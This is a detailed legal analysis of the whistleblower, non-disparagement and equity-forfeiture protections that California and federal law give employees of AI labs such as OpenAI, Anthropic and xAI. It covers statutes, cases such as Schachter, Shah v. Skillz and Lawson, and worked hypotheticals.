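# Whistleblower and Speech Protections for AI Lab Employees under California Law

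## What AI lab employees sign and what the law has to decide

Whistleblower and speech protections determine whether employees can criticise their employer or report a danger without losing their job or the pay they have earned. For people who build advanced AI, these protections come mostly from California law. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have their main offices in San Francisco. xAI, which makes Grok, gave Palo Alto as its principal place of business when it sued a former engineer in 2025. Federal law adds some protections, but a dispute over a lab employee's contract or dismissal usually starts with California's Labor Code.

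The subject drew wide attention in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign broad promises of silence or lose equity they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) credits this episode with starting the push for new legislation. Apart from exit agreements, the contracts that matter are ones employees accept long before they have anything to report.

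### The papers, from application to exit

AI lab employees may enter their first contract with a lab before they are hired. Under OpenAI's *Arbitration Agreement*, anyone who submits a job application agrees to take nearly every future dispute with the company to a private arbitrator, normally an employment lawyer or retired judge, instead of a court and jury. The agreement covers disputes over pay, trade secrets, retaliation and whistleblowing, although some statutes, such as the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate fraud, keep their whistleblower claims out of such agreements. Employees also give up class actions, so each must bring a claim alone, and a ruling for one does not bind OpenAI in another's case. OpenAI pays nearly all the arbitrator's fees, and the arbitrator can award an employee any individual remedy that a court could. The agreement puts few limits on what employees can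 say, and leaves them free to report to government agencies and to talk about claims of discrimination, harassment or retaliation.

The confidentiality and invention agreement that new hires sign restricts their speech. In it, they promise to keep the company's non-public information secret and agree that the company will own what they create at work. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against its former engineer quotes the form that the company requires every employee to sign as a condition of the job. The form defines "Confidential Information" to include trade secrets, software, data, know-how and any other non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. An unpublished result from a safety test would probably fit that definition. The duty of secrecy applies "during and after" employment, and an employee may disclose only what the work requires or what a company officer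 has expressly authorised.

Under the same form, a departing xAI employee must return all confidential material, delete any copies on personal devices, let the company check those devices on reasonable request, and sign a certificate of compliance if asked. Employees also agree that any breach or threatened breach causes irreparable injury, which helps xAI if it seeks a court order to stop a disclosure before it happens.

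A confidentiality agreement covers only non-public information, so an employee bound by nothing else could leave and call the company's published safety policy worthless. A separation agreement, which companies offer to departing employees, can prohibit even this. Typically the employee receives money or continued benefits and in return gives up any legal claims against the company. The company may also ask for a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise it, which can cover opinions and true, publicly available facts. An employee who refuses to sign usually loses only the extra money. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers were more threatening because the employee stood to lose equity that had already vested.

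### Pay that an employee cannot yet spend

An equity grant gives an employee shares, options to buy shares, or units that carry a part of future profits. The grant "vests", or becomes the employee's, in instalments as the employee stays in the job. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker) describes the standard model as four years of vesting with a one-year "cliff", which means that anyone who leaves in the first year gets nothing. Competition for staff has led some labs to shorten or remove the cliff. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and announced its end that December, and that xAI made a similar change. The purpose was to let new staff take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested.

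An engineer with a salary of $200,000 and a grant worth $6 million over four years earns $1.7 million a year if the share price stays flat, and 88% of that is equity. These round numbers are realistic. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, and salaries for many of its roles start above $200,000, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. If the company fires the engineer after exactly two years, the engineer loses the unvested half of the grant, $3 million, as under any ordinary vesting schedule. The engineer should keep the vested half, also $3 million, unless a forfeiture clause allows the company to cancel it. The engineer's salary over the same two years totals $400,000 before tax.

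Even with no forfeiture clause, the vested $3 million is hard to turn into cash. Shares in a private company don't trade on an exchange, so the engineer would have to find a buyer and usually get the company's permission to sell. OpenAI (2025) warned investors that nobody may transfer its equity without its written consent and that any unapproved transfer is void. The restriction also covers pledges, so the engineer would need consent to use the shares as security for a loan. Employees may also owe tax on stock pay before they can sell any of the stock to cover it.

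Employees usually turn such holdings into cash through a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, reported in June that OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years, which brought its employees more than $9 billion. The company decides whether and when to hold a sale, and on what terms. It can also arrange a sale for one person, or refuse to. xAI told the court that it had helped the engineer it was now suing to sell about $7 million of stock in the summer of 2025, in two sales, the second at his urging, because it valued his work and wanted to keep him. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that control over tender offers gives AI companies enormous leverage, including to obtain broad confidentiality promises.

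That leverage now differs between labs. Anthropic's common stock had no public market before its initial public offering (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), but the company listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity (Compton, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, 2026), an average of about $44 million each, though the real distribution is surely very uneven. They cannot sell it all at once because lock-up agreements, which bar insiders from selling for a period after a listing, release the shares in stages over the following year (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). Still, a published timetable leaves a company much less room to favour or punish an individual than a tender offer does. OpenAI's staff remain in the older position because its chief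 executive, Sam Altman, has put off the company's listing to 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026).

### Dismissal at will, and why the First Amendment does not prevent it

Besides the risks in their contracts, employees can lose their jobs. California presumes that employment is "at will". Under the California Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024), either side may end a job that has no fixed term by giving notice to the other, and the employer's reason can be arbitrary.

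An employer may not, however, fire an employee for a reason that violates fundamental public policy. *Grinzi v. San Diego Hospice Corp* (Huffman, 2004), a decision of the California Court of Appeal, lists the four situations in which the state's courts have let a dismissed employee sue on this ground: the employee refused to violate a statute, carried out a duty that a statute imposes, exercised a constitutional or statutory right, or reported a violation of a statute for the public's benefit. The policy has to rest on a constitutional or statutory provision that existed at the time of the firing, so that employers know in advance what they may not do. This is a serious limit for AI employees because legislators have not yet regulated many of the dangers these employees worry about, and an employee who warns of one may have no provision to point to.

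The First Amendment to the US Constitution does not fill the gap, because it guarantees free speech only against the government. Joan Grinzi, who had been a case manager at a private hospice for about 13 years, argued that it protected her. She alleged that the hospice had fired her for belonging, in her own time, to an investment group that it took for an illegal pyramid scheme. The court accepted her account of the facts for the purpose of the appeal but still ruled against her, reasoning that the amendment sets no policy about what a private employer may do. On the same principle, a newspaper may fire a reporter because it dislikes the views in the reporter's articles.

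A federal appeals court had reached the opposite result in 1983 in a case under Pennsylvania law, though courts in several other states had declined to follow it. Unlike the First Amendment, California's constitutional right to privacy binds private parties as well as the state, so employees can rely on it against a company. Connecticut has a statute that lets employees sue private employers who dismiss them for exercising First Amendment rights. The California court cited that statute as the kind of step a legislature could take and declined to infer the protection without one. The First Amendment would therefore protect a lab employee if the state tried to punish them for an essay criticizing OpenAI, but they would need a different source of law if OpenAI fired them for it.

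### Enforcement, punishment and reception

People debating whether lab employees "can speak" often confuse three questions: whether a court would enforce the contract, whether the employer may punish the employee for speaking, and whether the warning reaches anyone with the power to act on it.

The first is about whether a promise is valid. If a silencing clause is void, the company cannot win damages or a court order for breach of it. But a void clause can still keep people quiet. Bullock and Arnold note that the threat of a lawsuit may discourage a whistleblower even where the suit would fail. Sayidali and colleagues cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, that employees stay silent under unenforceable agreements because they do not know the agreements are unenforceable. The type of clause also affects who has to sue. A company must normally bring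 a claim to enforce a confidentiality agreement, but it can use a forfeiture clause just by canceling the shares. The employee then has to bring the claim and live without the money in the meantime.

An at-will employer does not need a breach of contract to dismiss someone. An employee who is not bound by any promise of silence may therefore still lose the job for speaking, unless a statute or a fundamental public policy forbids that reprisal. Protection from reprisal also does not guarantee that the employee's warning will have any effect.

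Bullock and Arnold offer a hypothetical case that shows how these differ. A company's internal tests show that its new model, with some coaxing, can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and misdescribes the test results in public. An employee reports the real results in confidence to a government agency. If the company sued for breach of confidence, the employee might well win, since a court might refuse to enforce the agreement against a genuine whistleblower. If the company instead fired the employee, it was doubtful in mid-2025 that the employee had any remedy. California's general whistleblower statute, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects reports of suspected violations of law, and it was far from clear that the company had violated any. (SB 53,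 the state's 2025 statute on frontier AI, has since strengthened protection for some reports of catastrophic risk.) The agency might also have had no authority to hold back the model.

### Who hears the concern

If the employee in that example had given the test results to someone other than an agency, their legal position would have been different.

An employee can raise a concern with a manager or the board, who have the most direct control and can delay a release the same day. Telling a manager normally discloses nothing to an outsider, so the confidentiality agreement is rarely an issue. But the people who hear the concern may have made the decision it is about, and they also control the employee's job and access to tender offers.

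Company contracts allow employees to report to government bodies more often than to any other outside audience. OpenAI states that its arbitration agreement does not stop anyone from reporting to bodies including the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Department of Labor and law enforcement. But a given agency may be unable to do anything about an AI model. Bullock and Arnold described the federal government's powers to gather information about AI as almost nonexistent in 2025.

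Reports to Congress need separate treatment because a committee can hold hearings, demand documents and draft a law, but it cannot fine a company or order it to withdraw a product. A statute that protects reports to an "agency" also may not clearly cover a private conversation with a senator's staff.

Most whistleblower protection schemes give the least protection to employees who go to the press or the public. Publicity can make a company change course quickly, as it did when OpenAI backed down over its exit papers, but an employee who speaks to a journalist risks breaching every contract described above. Lawmakers have been cautious about protecting public disclosures, partly because a broad right to disclose could let a disgruntled employee pass technical secrets to competitors. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would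 protect an employee who reports a substantial and specific danger to the appropriate officials or inside the company, even if nobody has broken a law. Bullock and Arnold think the bill would probably not protect an employee who gave the same information to a newspaper or a watchdog group.

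## California's limits on silencing clauses and equity forfeiture before 2024

Before anyone drafted a whistleblower law for AI companies, California law voided some of the promises employers ask for. An employer could not make departing employees keep quiet about conduct they reasonably thought was illegal, and it could not cancel a pension because a retired employee had joined a competitor. But an employer could, and still can, pay for a promise not to criticise dangerous but legal conduct. The law was much less clear on whether a company could get the same promise by threatening to cancel vested equity.

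### Speech about unlawful acts

The main limit on non-disparagement clauses is section 12964.5 of the California Government Code. It originally covered only promises that an employer required in exchange for a job, a raise or a bonus, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 331 (Leyva) Analysis*. Senate Bill 331, the "Silenced No More Act", extended it to separation agreements. The bill followed the #MeToo movement and took effect on 1 January 2022, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Department Releases Guidance Addressing Confidentiality and Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2022).

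An employer may not require current staff or new hires to sign a non-disparagement agreement "to the extent" that it denies them the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace. A separation agreement may not prohibit departing staff from making such disclosures. A provision that violates either rule is unenforceable, and an employer that uses one commits an unlawful employment practice.

Any clause that limits what an employee can disclose about workplace conditions must also state, in wording close to the statute's own, that the employee can still discuss unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and "any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful". An employee who reasonably suspects fraud is therefore protected even if the company turns out to have done nothing illegal. The words "in the workplace" are less helpful to employees, because a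 company could argue that they cover the treatment of staff but not, for example, a false statement to customers about a model's safety. The broad definition of unlawful acts favours the employee, but the statute's examples come from discrimination law.

The department's guidance, *Employment, Separation, and Settlement Agreements* (2022), gives a promise to make no statement that would cause "harm or embarrassment to the Company" as an example of an illegal clause. An employer can fix the clause by adding the carve-out and still ban embarrassing statements about everything else.

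SB 331 also requires employers to tell departing employees that they have a right to consult a lawyer, and to give them at least five business days to do so. Employees may sign the agreement sooner if their choice is knowing and voluntary, but the employer may not hurry them by threatening to withdraw or worsen the offer, or by giving better terms to people who sign early.

The exceptions are fairly wide. Employers may keep the amount of a severance payment secret and protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace. They may ask for a general release, in which the employee gives up all legal claims, if the release is otherwise valid. The section does not apply to a negotiated settlement of a discrimination or harassment claim that the employee has already filed, although a separate statute protects the right to disclose the facts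 in many such cases.

### Speech about working conditions

Section 232.5 of the California Labor Code, added in 2002, protects employees who disclose information about their employer's working conditions, whether or not anything illegal has happened. An employer may not make silence about those conditions a requirement of the job, require employees to sign away the right to disclose them, or punish employees who do. The section is not meant to allow disclosure of proprietary information, trade secrets or legally privileged material.

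A lab employee could rely on this section to disclose that the safety team worked 80-hour weeks or had lost half its staff. A model's skill at writing malware would be harder to describe as a working condition, and the test results that demonstrate it are probably proprietary. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a law firm's guide for employers, also warns that federal labour law may override the statute where employees complain together about their conditions.

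The federal National Labor Relations Act gives employees a right to discuss and act together on pay and working conditions, including safety. It applies in workplaces without a union but does not cover supervisors, as the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) notes. It therefore probably protects a research engineer who manages nobody, but not the head of a safety team.

In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board applied the National Labor Relations Act to severance agreements with confidentiality and non-disparagement terms that a hospital had offered to furloughed employees. An administrative law judge had found the terms lawful because, according to the Sixth Circuit's *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb*, the agreements were voluntary, went only to separated workers and did not affect benefits they had already accrued. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *NLRB Rules Severance Agreements with Confidentiality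 Provisions Violate Employee NLRA Rights* reports that the Board disagreed, ruling that an employer breaks the law simply by offering a severance agreement whose terms tend to interfere with employees' rights under the act, and that it overruled two of its 2020 decisions.

*McLaren* was still the rule in mid-2026, but it may not last, so a lab employee deciding what to sign would be unwise to depend on it. The Board's acting general counsel withdrew the official guidance on *McLaren* in February 2025, but such guidance does not bind the Board. The Board applied *McLaren* in April 2026, mainly because it lacked the three votes it traditionally requires to overturn a precedent (Franczek, *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now*, 2026). A judge applied it against another employer the next month (Venable, *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb*, 2026). The Board has since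 gained a new majority, and Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* names *McLaren* among the likely targets. The current general counsel has put precedent on severance clauses first on her list to challenge when a suitable case arises (Foley, *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb*).

### The promise an employer can still buy

These rules don't protect speech about dangers that may be legal. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, a lab releases a model that can plan devastating cyberattacks and misdescribes its test results. Suppose a former employee of that lab accepted severance money and signed a non-disparagement clause with the proper carve-out. The employee may say, "I think the company defrauded its investors", if there is reasonable cause to believe it. But if the employee writes an essay saying that the safeguards are feeble and the company should never have released the model, the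 essay criticizes a decision that may have been legal. The company could then sue for breach of the clause, even if every fact in the essay was already public.

The employee therefore has to connect the danger to a violation of the law. Each new legal duty on AI developers broadens the exception, because breaching the duty is unlawful, but very few such duties existed before 2024.

An employee could still ask a court to refuse enforcement on public policy grounds, but an earlier California case was discouraging. Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, objected to an exit agreement that would have barred him from disparaging the firm. He argued that the clause violated section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and the California Supreme Court did not review that point when it decided the rest of his case in 2008.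 Bullock and Arnold wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's promise not to enforce its exit terms had left the underlying law unchanged, so another lab could still propose similarly broad restrictions.

### Forfeiture for joining a competitor

California gives employees much stronger rights to change jobs than to criticise a former employer. Section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code, whose substance dates from 1872, makes a contract void to the extent that it restrains anyone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". The exceptions cover the sale of a business and the break-up of a company or partnership.

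The California Supreme Court established in *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp* (1965) that a company can restrain a former employee from competing by penalizing competition, even if it doesn't forbid it. Michael Muggill left his employer in July 1960 with a full right to a pension and joined a competitor that October. In December the company's retirement committee stopped his pension under a term that let it cut off anyone who competed with the company. The court held the term void, relying on a 1916 case about a man who had agreed to pay $5,000 if he competed with the buyers of his stock. In that case, the court had reasoned that the agreement restrained him to the extent that the payment deterred him from competing. Losing a pension has the same effect. The court left an exception for terms necessary to protect trade secrets.

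Section 16600 protects work, so it would help an engineer whose lab cancelled the vested shares of anyone who joined a rival. The threat of losing $3 million in vested shares for criticising a lab restrains an engineer's speech just as the lost pension restrained Muggill's choice of work. To challenge a non-disparagement clause under section 16600, however, the engineer would have to show that staying silent meant staying out of a profession. A former employee who wanted to become a technology journalist, or to publish independent evaluations of AI models, would have a serious argument, though *Muggill* did not decide the question.

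Edwards's case made the rule on competition stricter. When Arthur Andersen hired him in 1997, it required him to promise that for 18 months after leaving he would not do the same kind of work for clients he had recently served. The firm later sold his practice group to the bank HSBC, but would release him from this promise only if he signed the exit agreement. He refused, partly because he feared he would lose his right to have the firm cover any liability he incurred on the job. Arthur Andersen fired him without severance, and HSBC withdrew its job offer.

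In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008), the California Supreme Court held that an employee's promise not to serve certain clients was void, even though he remained free to serve others. It also rejected the federal courts' exception for narrow restraints. One of the cases behind that exception had allowed IBM to make an employee forfeit stock options for joining a competitor within six months. After *Edwards*, a company could hardly count on that result in a California court. The California Supreme Court later took a more flexible approach in *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc.* (2020), but that case concerned a term in a settlement between two companies, not an employee's contract.

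Edwards lost his challenge to the release of "any and all" claims in his exit agreement. He argued that the release was illegal because it covered his right to have the firm pay his work-related losses, a right no employee can waive. The majority held that such a release does not reach rights that employees cannot waive and is otherwise valid. Justice Kennard disagreed, noting that the release mentioned losses and expenses arising from employment, which is almost the statute's own wording. The result is reasonable for a lawyer who knows which rights survive, but an employee who reads "any and all" on the last day of work is likely to think that none do. SB 331 avoids this problem for disclosures about unlawful acts in the workplace by requiring the agreement itself to state the exception.

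### Pay that is already due

Wage law could help the engineer more directly. An employer must pay all earned wages immediately when it dismisses someone, and normally within 72 hours when an employee quits. Under section 206.5 of the California Labor Code, an employer may not "require the execution of a release" of claims to wages that are due unless it has paid them. A release that breaks this rule is void, and demanding one is a misdemeanor. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) warns employers that withholding a bonus or deferred pay to pressure a departing employee can backfire for this reason.

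The rule does not apply when the parties genuinely dispute whether the wages are owed. *Employee's Release of Wage Claims Enforceable* (Glazer, 2009) describes a case against the bank Wachovia in which the Court of Appeal upheld a release for this reason. The statute deals with releases of claims, and a promise not to criticise the company is not literally a release, though a separation agreement usually contains both. If the release is void, the employee can argue that the promise of silence was part of the same illegal demand and should be void too, but the statute does not expressly say so.

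The limits on equity forfeiture depend on whether equity counts as wages and when an employee has earned it. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009). David Schachter, a stockbroker, chose to take 5% of his pay as restricted stock, which he bought at a 25% discount and could not sell for two years. In return, he agreed to lose both the stock and the pay he had put into it if he resigned during that time. He resigned in March 1996, well before his first shares would have vested, and sued to recover the money.

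The court agreed that restricted stock is a form of wages but ruled against Schachter because he had not earned it. An employee earns incentive pay only by meeting its conditions, which may include staying for a set time. Schachter had accepted that condition and then left. The court noted that the plan would have returned his money if Citigroup had dismissed him without cause.

*Schachter* is unfavorable to employees who lose unvested equity, but it helps those whose equity has vested. If restricted stock is wages and an employee has met every condition for it, the natural conclusion is that the employee has earned it and the employer may not take it back. Section 219 of the Labor Code also prevents the parties from setting aside the wage-payment rules by agreement.

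A company would argue that it can add further conditions to the original grant, such as signing a release on departure. In a 1982 decision, the court considered a similar condition on vacation pay, which staff could claim only after reaching their work anniversary. It treated the condition as an attempt to take back pay that employees had been earning daily. In *Schachter*, it confined that reasoning to vacation pay, partly because a statute expressly protects vested vacation time. The case law therefore does not settle whether a company may grant stock, let it vest, and still make it conditional on signing a release on departure.

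### Different answers for different kinds of equity

Much startup equity takes the form of options, which give employees the right to buy shares at a fixed price, rather than restricted stock. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, the California Court of Appeal held that options are not wages. The ruling came in April 2024 but interpreted a long-standing wage statute. Gautam Shah had joined Skillz, a mobile gaming company, for a salary of $160,000 and options to buy shares at 34 cents each. In January 2018 he asked for a promotion and more pay. Within days the company searched his email, found that he had sent a confidential report to his personal account, and dismissed him for cause without interviewing him. Under the equity plan, dismissal for cause cancelled even his vested options.

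CalChamber's *Stock Options Are Not “Wages” in California* (2024) explains the court's reasoning that wages are "amounts" paid for work, while an option is a contractual right to buy something whose price moves unpredictably. Shah therefore had no claim to the punitive damages and lawyers' fees he had sought by treating the options as wages. He could still sue for breach of contract, and the jury found that Skillz had broken its agreements with him and awarded him more than $11.5 million. The trial judge cut the award to about $4.4 million, and the Court of Appeal restored roughly $2.3 million.

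The appeal court also let Shah recover what his options would have been worth after Skillz went public in December 2020. The shares had sold for 96 cents in private sales that began in late 2018, and they sold for about $20 in the second half of June 2021. This may be the most useful part of the case for employees of private AI labs, because a company that wrongly cancels equity while it is hard to sell may still have to pay what the equity later became worth.

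The Court of Appeal distinguished *Schachter* because that case involved restricted stock, according to *Court Of Appeal Holds Stock Options Are Not Wages*. JD Supra's *Stock Options Are Not Wages* concludes that an employer still may not make a departing employee forfeit vested restricted stock or restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares on a future date. That reading is sensible, but employers could dispute it for restricted stock units. In June 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Apple could exclude the units from overtime calculations (Mayer Brown, *Federal Court Rules RSUs Can Be Excluded from FLSA Overtime Calculations*, 2026), calling them "almost identical in purpose, form, and function" to options (OnLabor, 2026). He was applying a federal overtime statute with its own exceptions, so the decision does not control California wage law, but a company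 could use the comparison to argue that the units, like Shah's options, are not wages.

OpenAI's staff also held profit participation units, which carry a share of future profits and which neither precedent clearly covers. *Schachter* lists profit-sharing plans as wages, which favours the employee. But the units' value is as hard to fix in advance as an option's, which favours the company. California legislators have not resolved the point. A law in force since January 2026 requires employers to include expected equity in job advertisements but does not expressly change the meaning of "wages" in other disputes, according to the National Law Review's *California Expands Pay Transparency Requirements* (2025).

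### Contracts that choose another state's law

An employer might try to avoid these rules by writing a contract under the law of Delaware, where many technology companies are incorporated. Section 925 of the California Labor Code bars employers from requiring people who primarily live and work in California, "as a condition of employment", to bring a California dispute elsewhere or give up the substantive protection of California law. It covers arbitration as well as court cases and applies to contracts made, changed or extended since the start of 2017. If the employee objects to such a term, the dispute is heard in California under California law, and the court may order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

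Section 925 does not cover a lab's employees in London or New York. It also may not cover exit agreements. A departing employee offered severance is not agreeing to anything as a condition of employment, so the company can argue that it can choose Delaware law for the separation agreement. It could make the same argument about an equity plan that the employee joined separately from the job.

Employees lose the section's protection if their own lawyer negotiated the choice of law or forum. SB 331's right to consult a lawyer doesn't trigger this exception by itself, since a lawyer can advise on a severance offer without negotiating those terms. But a senior researcher whose lawyer negotiates the whole contract could lose California's protection.

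### When a promise lacks a fair exchange

Apart from the statutes, an employee can use two general defences from contract law. One is that a promise is normally binding only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. A company that already owes an employee vested equity gives nothing new by handing it over. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, an online post by a lawyer who was not licensed in California and had not seen the contracts, applied this principle to OpenAI's exit terms. The lawyer argued that a company can give at-will employees new terms in exchange for continued employment, but must offer a new benefit before attaching terms to equity that has already vested.

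The same post identifies two ways around the defence. The company could add a small benefit, such as its own promise not to disparage the employee, because courts do not usually ask whether the two sides exchanged things of equal value. It could also rely on the terms of the original grant. If the employee agreed then to sign a "general release" on leaving, and the contract defined that phrase to include a promise of silence, the company would be enforcing an existing agreement. Without such a definition, the employee could argue that a general release ordinarily waives legal claims, not the right to criticise.

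The other defence is unconscionability. California courts may refuse to enforce an unreasonably harsh or one-sided term if the employee also had no real chance to negotiate it or did not expect it. Courts require both kinds of unfairness, but a great deal of one can make up for less of the other. The lawyer who wrote the post doubted that the defence would work for OpenAI's employees, who have more bargaining power than most. That may be too pessimistic about exit papers, because an engineer with rival job offers can bargain hard over a new contract but has much less power over $3 million that the old employer already controls.

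### The same clause offered three times

Suppose a San Francisco lab asks the engineer to promise never to make a statement that could damage its reputation. The promise includes the carve-out for unlawful acts and an exception for working conditions. The engineer wants to publish an essay that uses public information to argue that the lab's latest release was legal but reckless.

If the clause was in the engineer's original employment contract, the job itself was the consideration. The contract has the wording that section 12964.5 requires, and the engineer had no right to five business days of review because that right applies only to separation agreements. The engineer could argue that the clause is unconscionable because it was a non-negotiable condition of the job and lasts for life. Unless that argument succeeds, the lab has a good chance of enforcing the clause against the essay.

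The lab's position is strongest if it offers to pay for the engineer's silence when the engineer leaves. Suppose it offers $150,000 that it does not owe, tells the engineer about the right to a lawyer and allows a week to decide. The engineer can refuse, keep the vested shares and publish the essay, or take the money and give up the right to publish it. The best remaining objection is *McLaren*, if the engineer was not a supervisor and the Board has not overruled it, but an essay about a product may have too little to do with working conditions.

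Now suppose the lab offers no new money and threatens to cancel the $3 million in vested equity unless the engineer signs. Section 12964.5 does not help the engineer, because the carve-out is still there and the essay is still about lawful conduct. The engineer can argue instead that the lab is offering only what it already owes. If the equity is restricted stock, *Schachter* supports treating it as earned wages that the lab cannot withhold to obtain a release. If the engineer holds options, under *Shah* there is no wage claim, only a claim for breach of contract, which depends on what the equity plan allows. The lab's best defence would be a plan that clearly made vested equity conditional on signing.

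If the plan contained no such condition, the engineer would probably have the better case but might wait a long time to prove it. The Court of Appeal ruled on Shah's damages in April 2024, more than six years after Skillz cancelled his options in January 2018.

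## Routes for reporting a concern before there was an AI statute

A lab can fire an employee for speaking out even if it cannot enforce the employee's agreement to stay silent. Before SB 53 took effect in 2026, employees relied mainly on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, for protection against such retaliation. The statute strongly protects an employee who tells a manager or an agency that the company is breaking the law, but it gives almost no protection to one who reports a danger that no law forbids.

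### What an employee has to report, and to whom

California enacted the section in 1984 to protect employees who reported suspected violations to the government. In 2003, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, legislators added protection for employees who refuse to break the law. In 2013, they added protection for reports made inside private companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) made the latest changes, which took effect in January 2024.

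Employees may report a violation to a public agency or the police, to a manager above them, or to a colleague whose role includes the power to "investigate, discover, or correct" it. Testimony to a public body that is holding an investigation or hearing also counts, and that should include a congressional committee hearing. An employer breaks the law if it punishes someone because it believes they have made such a report or may make one.

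The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. This test is objective, according to Justice Liu's opinion in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), so a sincere belief is not enough if no reasonable person would share it, but a reasonable belief is enough even if it turns out to be wrong. The opinion excludes disagreements about policy choices and discretionary decisions, and most arguments over whether to release a model would fall into those categories.

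Employees do not have to name the law they have in mind when they report a concern. The state's model jury instruction for these claims, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2025), takes this rule from a 2019 case against Riverside County. Under the same instruction, the employee's motive is irrelevant, and a report counts even if making it was part of the employee's job. This last rule helps members of a lab's safety team, whose job is to find problems and write them up.

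The reported violation does not have to be the employer's. Farella Braun + Martel's *California Court Approves Retaliation Protection For Private Police Report* describes the case of Cardenas, an employee who said a dental practice had dismissed her for reporting the theft of her wedding ring to the police. The practice argued that the report served only her private interests. She won about $118,000, and the Court of Appeal upheld the verdict. As Oncidi (2015) explains in *Cardenas v. M. Fanaian, D.D.S., Inc*, the court held that the violation does not have to arise from the employer's business or offend a fundamental public policy. On that reasoning, the section would also protect a lab employee who told the police that a customer was using the company's model to commit fraud.

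*Kolla's* settled that a report counts even when the recipient already knows the facts. A bartender at an Orange County nightclub complained to the owner in April 2014 that he had not paid her for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. The Court of Appeal ruled that she had "disclosed" nothing because the owner already knew he had not paid her. The California Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that the person responsible for a violation is often well placed to correct it, and that excluding reports of known facts would also deny protection to a second employee who backs up a colleague's report. The ruling matters to lab employees because the manager who hears a complaint about a misleading test summary may well have approved the summary.

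Employees who refuse to take part in something they believe is illegal face a stricter test than those who report it. A refusal is protected only if the activity would actually have broken the law, and the judge, not the jury, decides whether it would have. For example, an engineer might refuse a manager's instruction to remove some bad results from a report to a regulator. If the edit would have been legal, the refusal is not protected, however reasonable the engineer's suspicion was. If the engineer also tells the company's lawyers about the instruction, reasonable suspicion is enough to protect that disclosure.

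### The Attorney General's hotline

California also has a hotline for people who do not know which agency to approach. Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code requires the Attorney General to run it, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains. Callers can report possible violations of state or federal law, or a company's breach of its fiduciary duties to shareholders, investors or employees. During the initial review, officials must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential.

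The Attorney General's office refers each call to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation. This suits a complaint about unpaid wages, where the appropriate authority is obvious. Before SB 53, there was no obvious authority to receive a call about a model's ability to plan cyberattacks, unless the caller could connect the concern to an existing law, such as the one on false advertising.

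### Proving why the company acted

Few employers admit to firing someone for a report, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. Under section 1102.6, added in 2003, the employee must first show that the protected report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, on the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee for legitimate, independent reasons even without the report.

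Some courts kept using an older, harder test from federal discrimination law that required employees to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. Justice Kruger's opinion in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022) ended that practice. Wallen Lawson stocked PPG's paint products in Lowe's stores in Southern California. He said that in spring 2017 his supervisor, Clarence Moore, began ordering him to tint slow-selling paint in shades no customer had requested, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson filed two anonymous complaints with PPG's ethics hotline and told Moore he would not take part.

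PPG investigated and eventually told Moore to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Lawson had been missing sales targets, and his scores on store visits had fallen. Some months later, Moore and his supervisor recommended firing Lawson, and the company did. A federal district judge ruled for PPG without a trial because Lawson could not show that the complaints about his performance were a pretext.

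The California Supreme Court held that Lawson did not have to prove that PPG's stated reason for firing him was a pretext. An employer can have both a real grievance about someone's work and a retaliatory motive, and if the retaliatory motive contributed to the decision, the employee has met the burden. PPG warned that this would send too many weak cases to trial, and the court replied that the company should take that up with the Legislature. The court did not decide whether Lawson should win.

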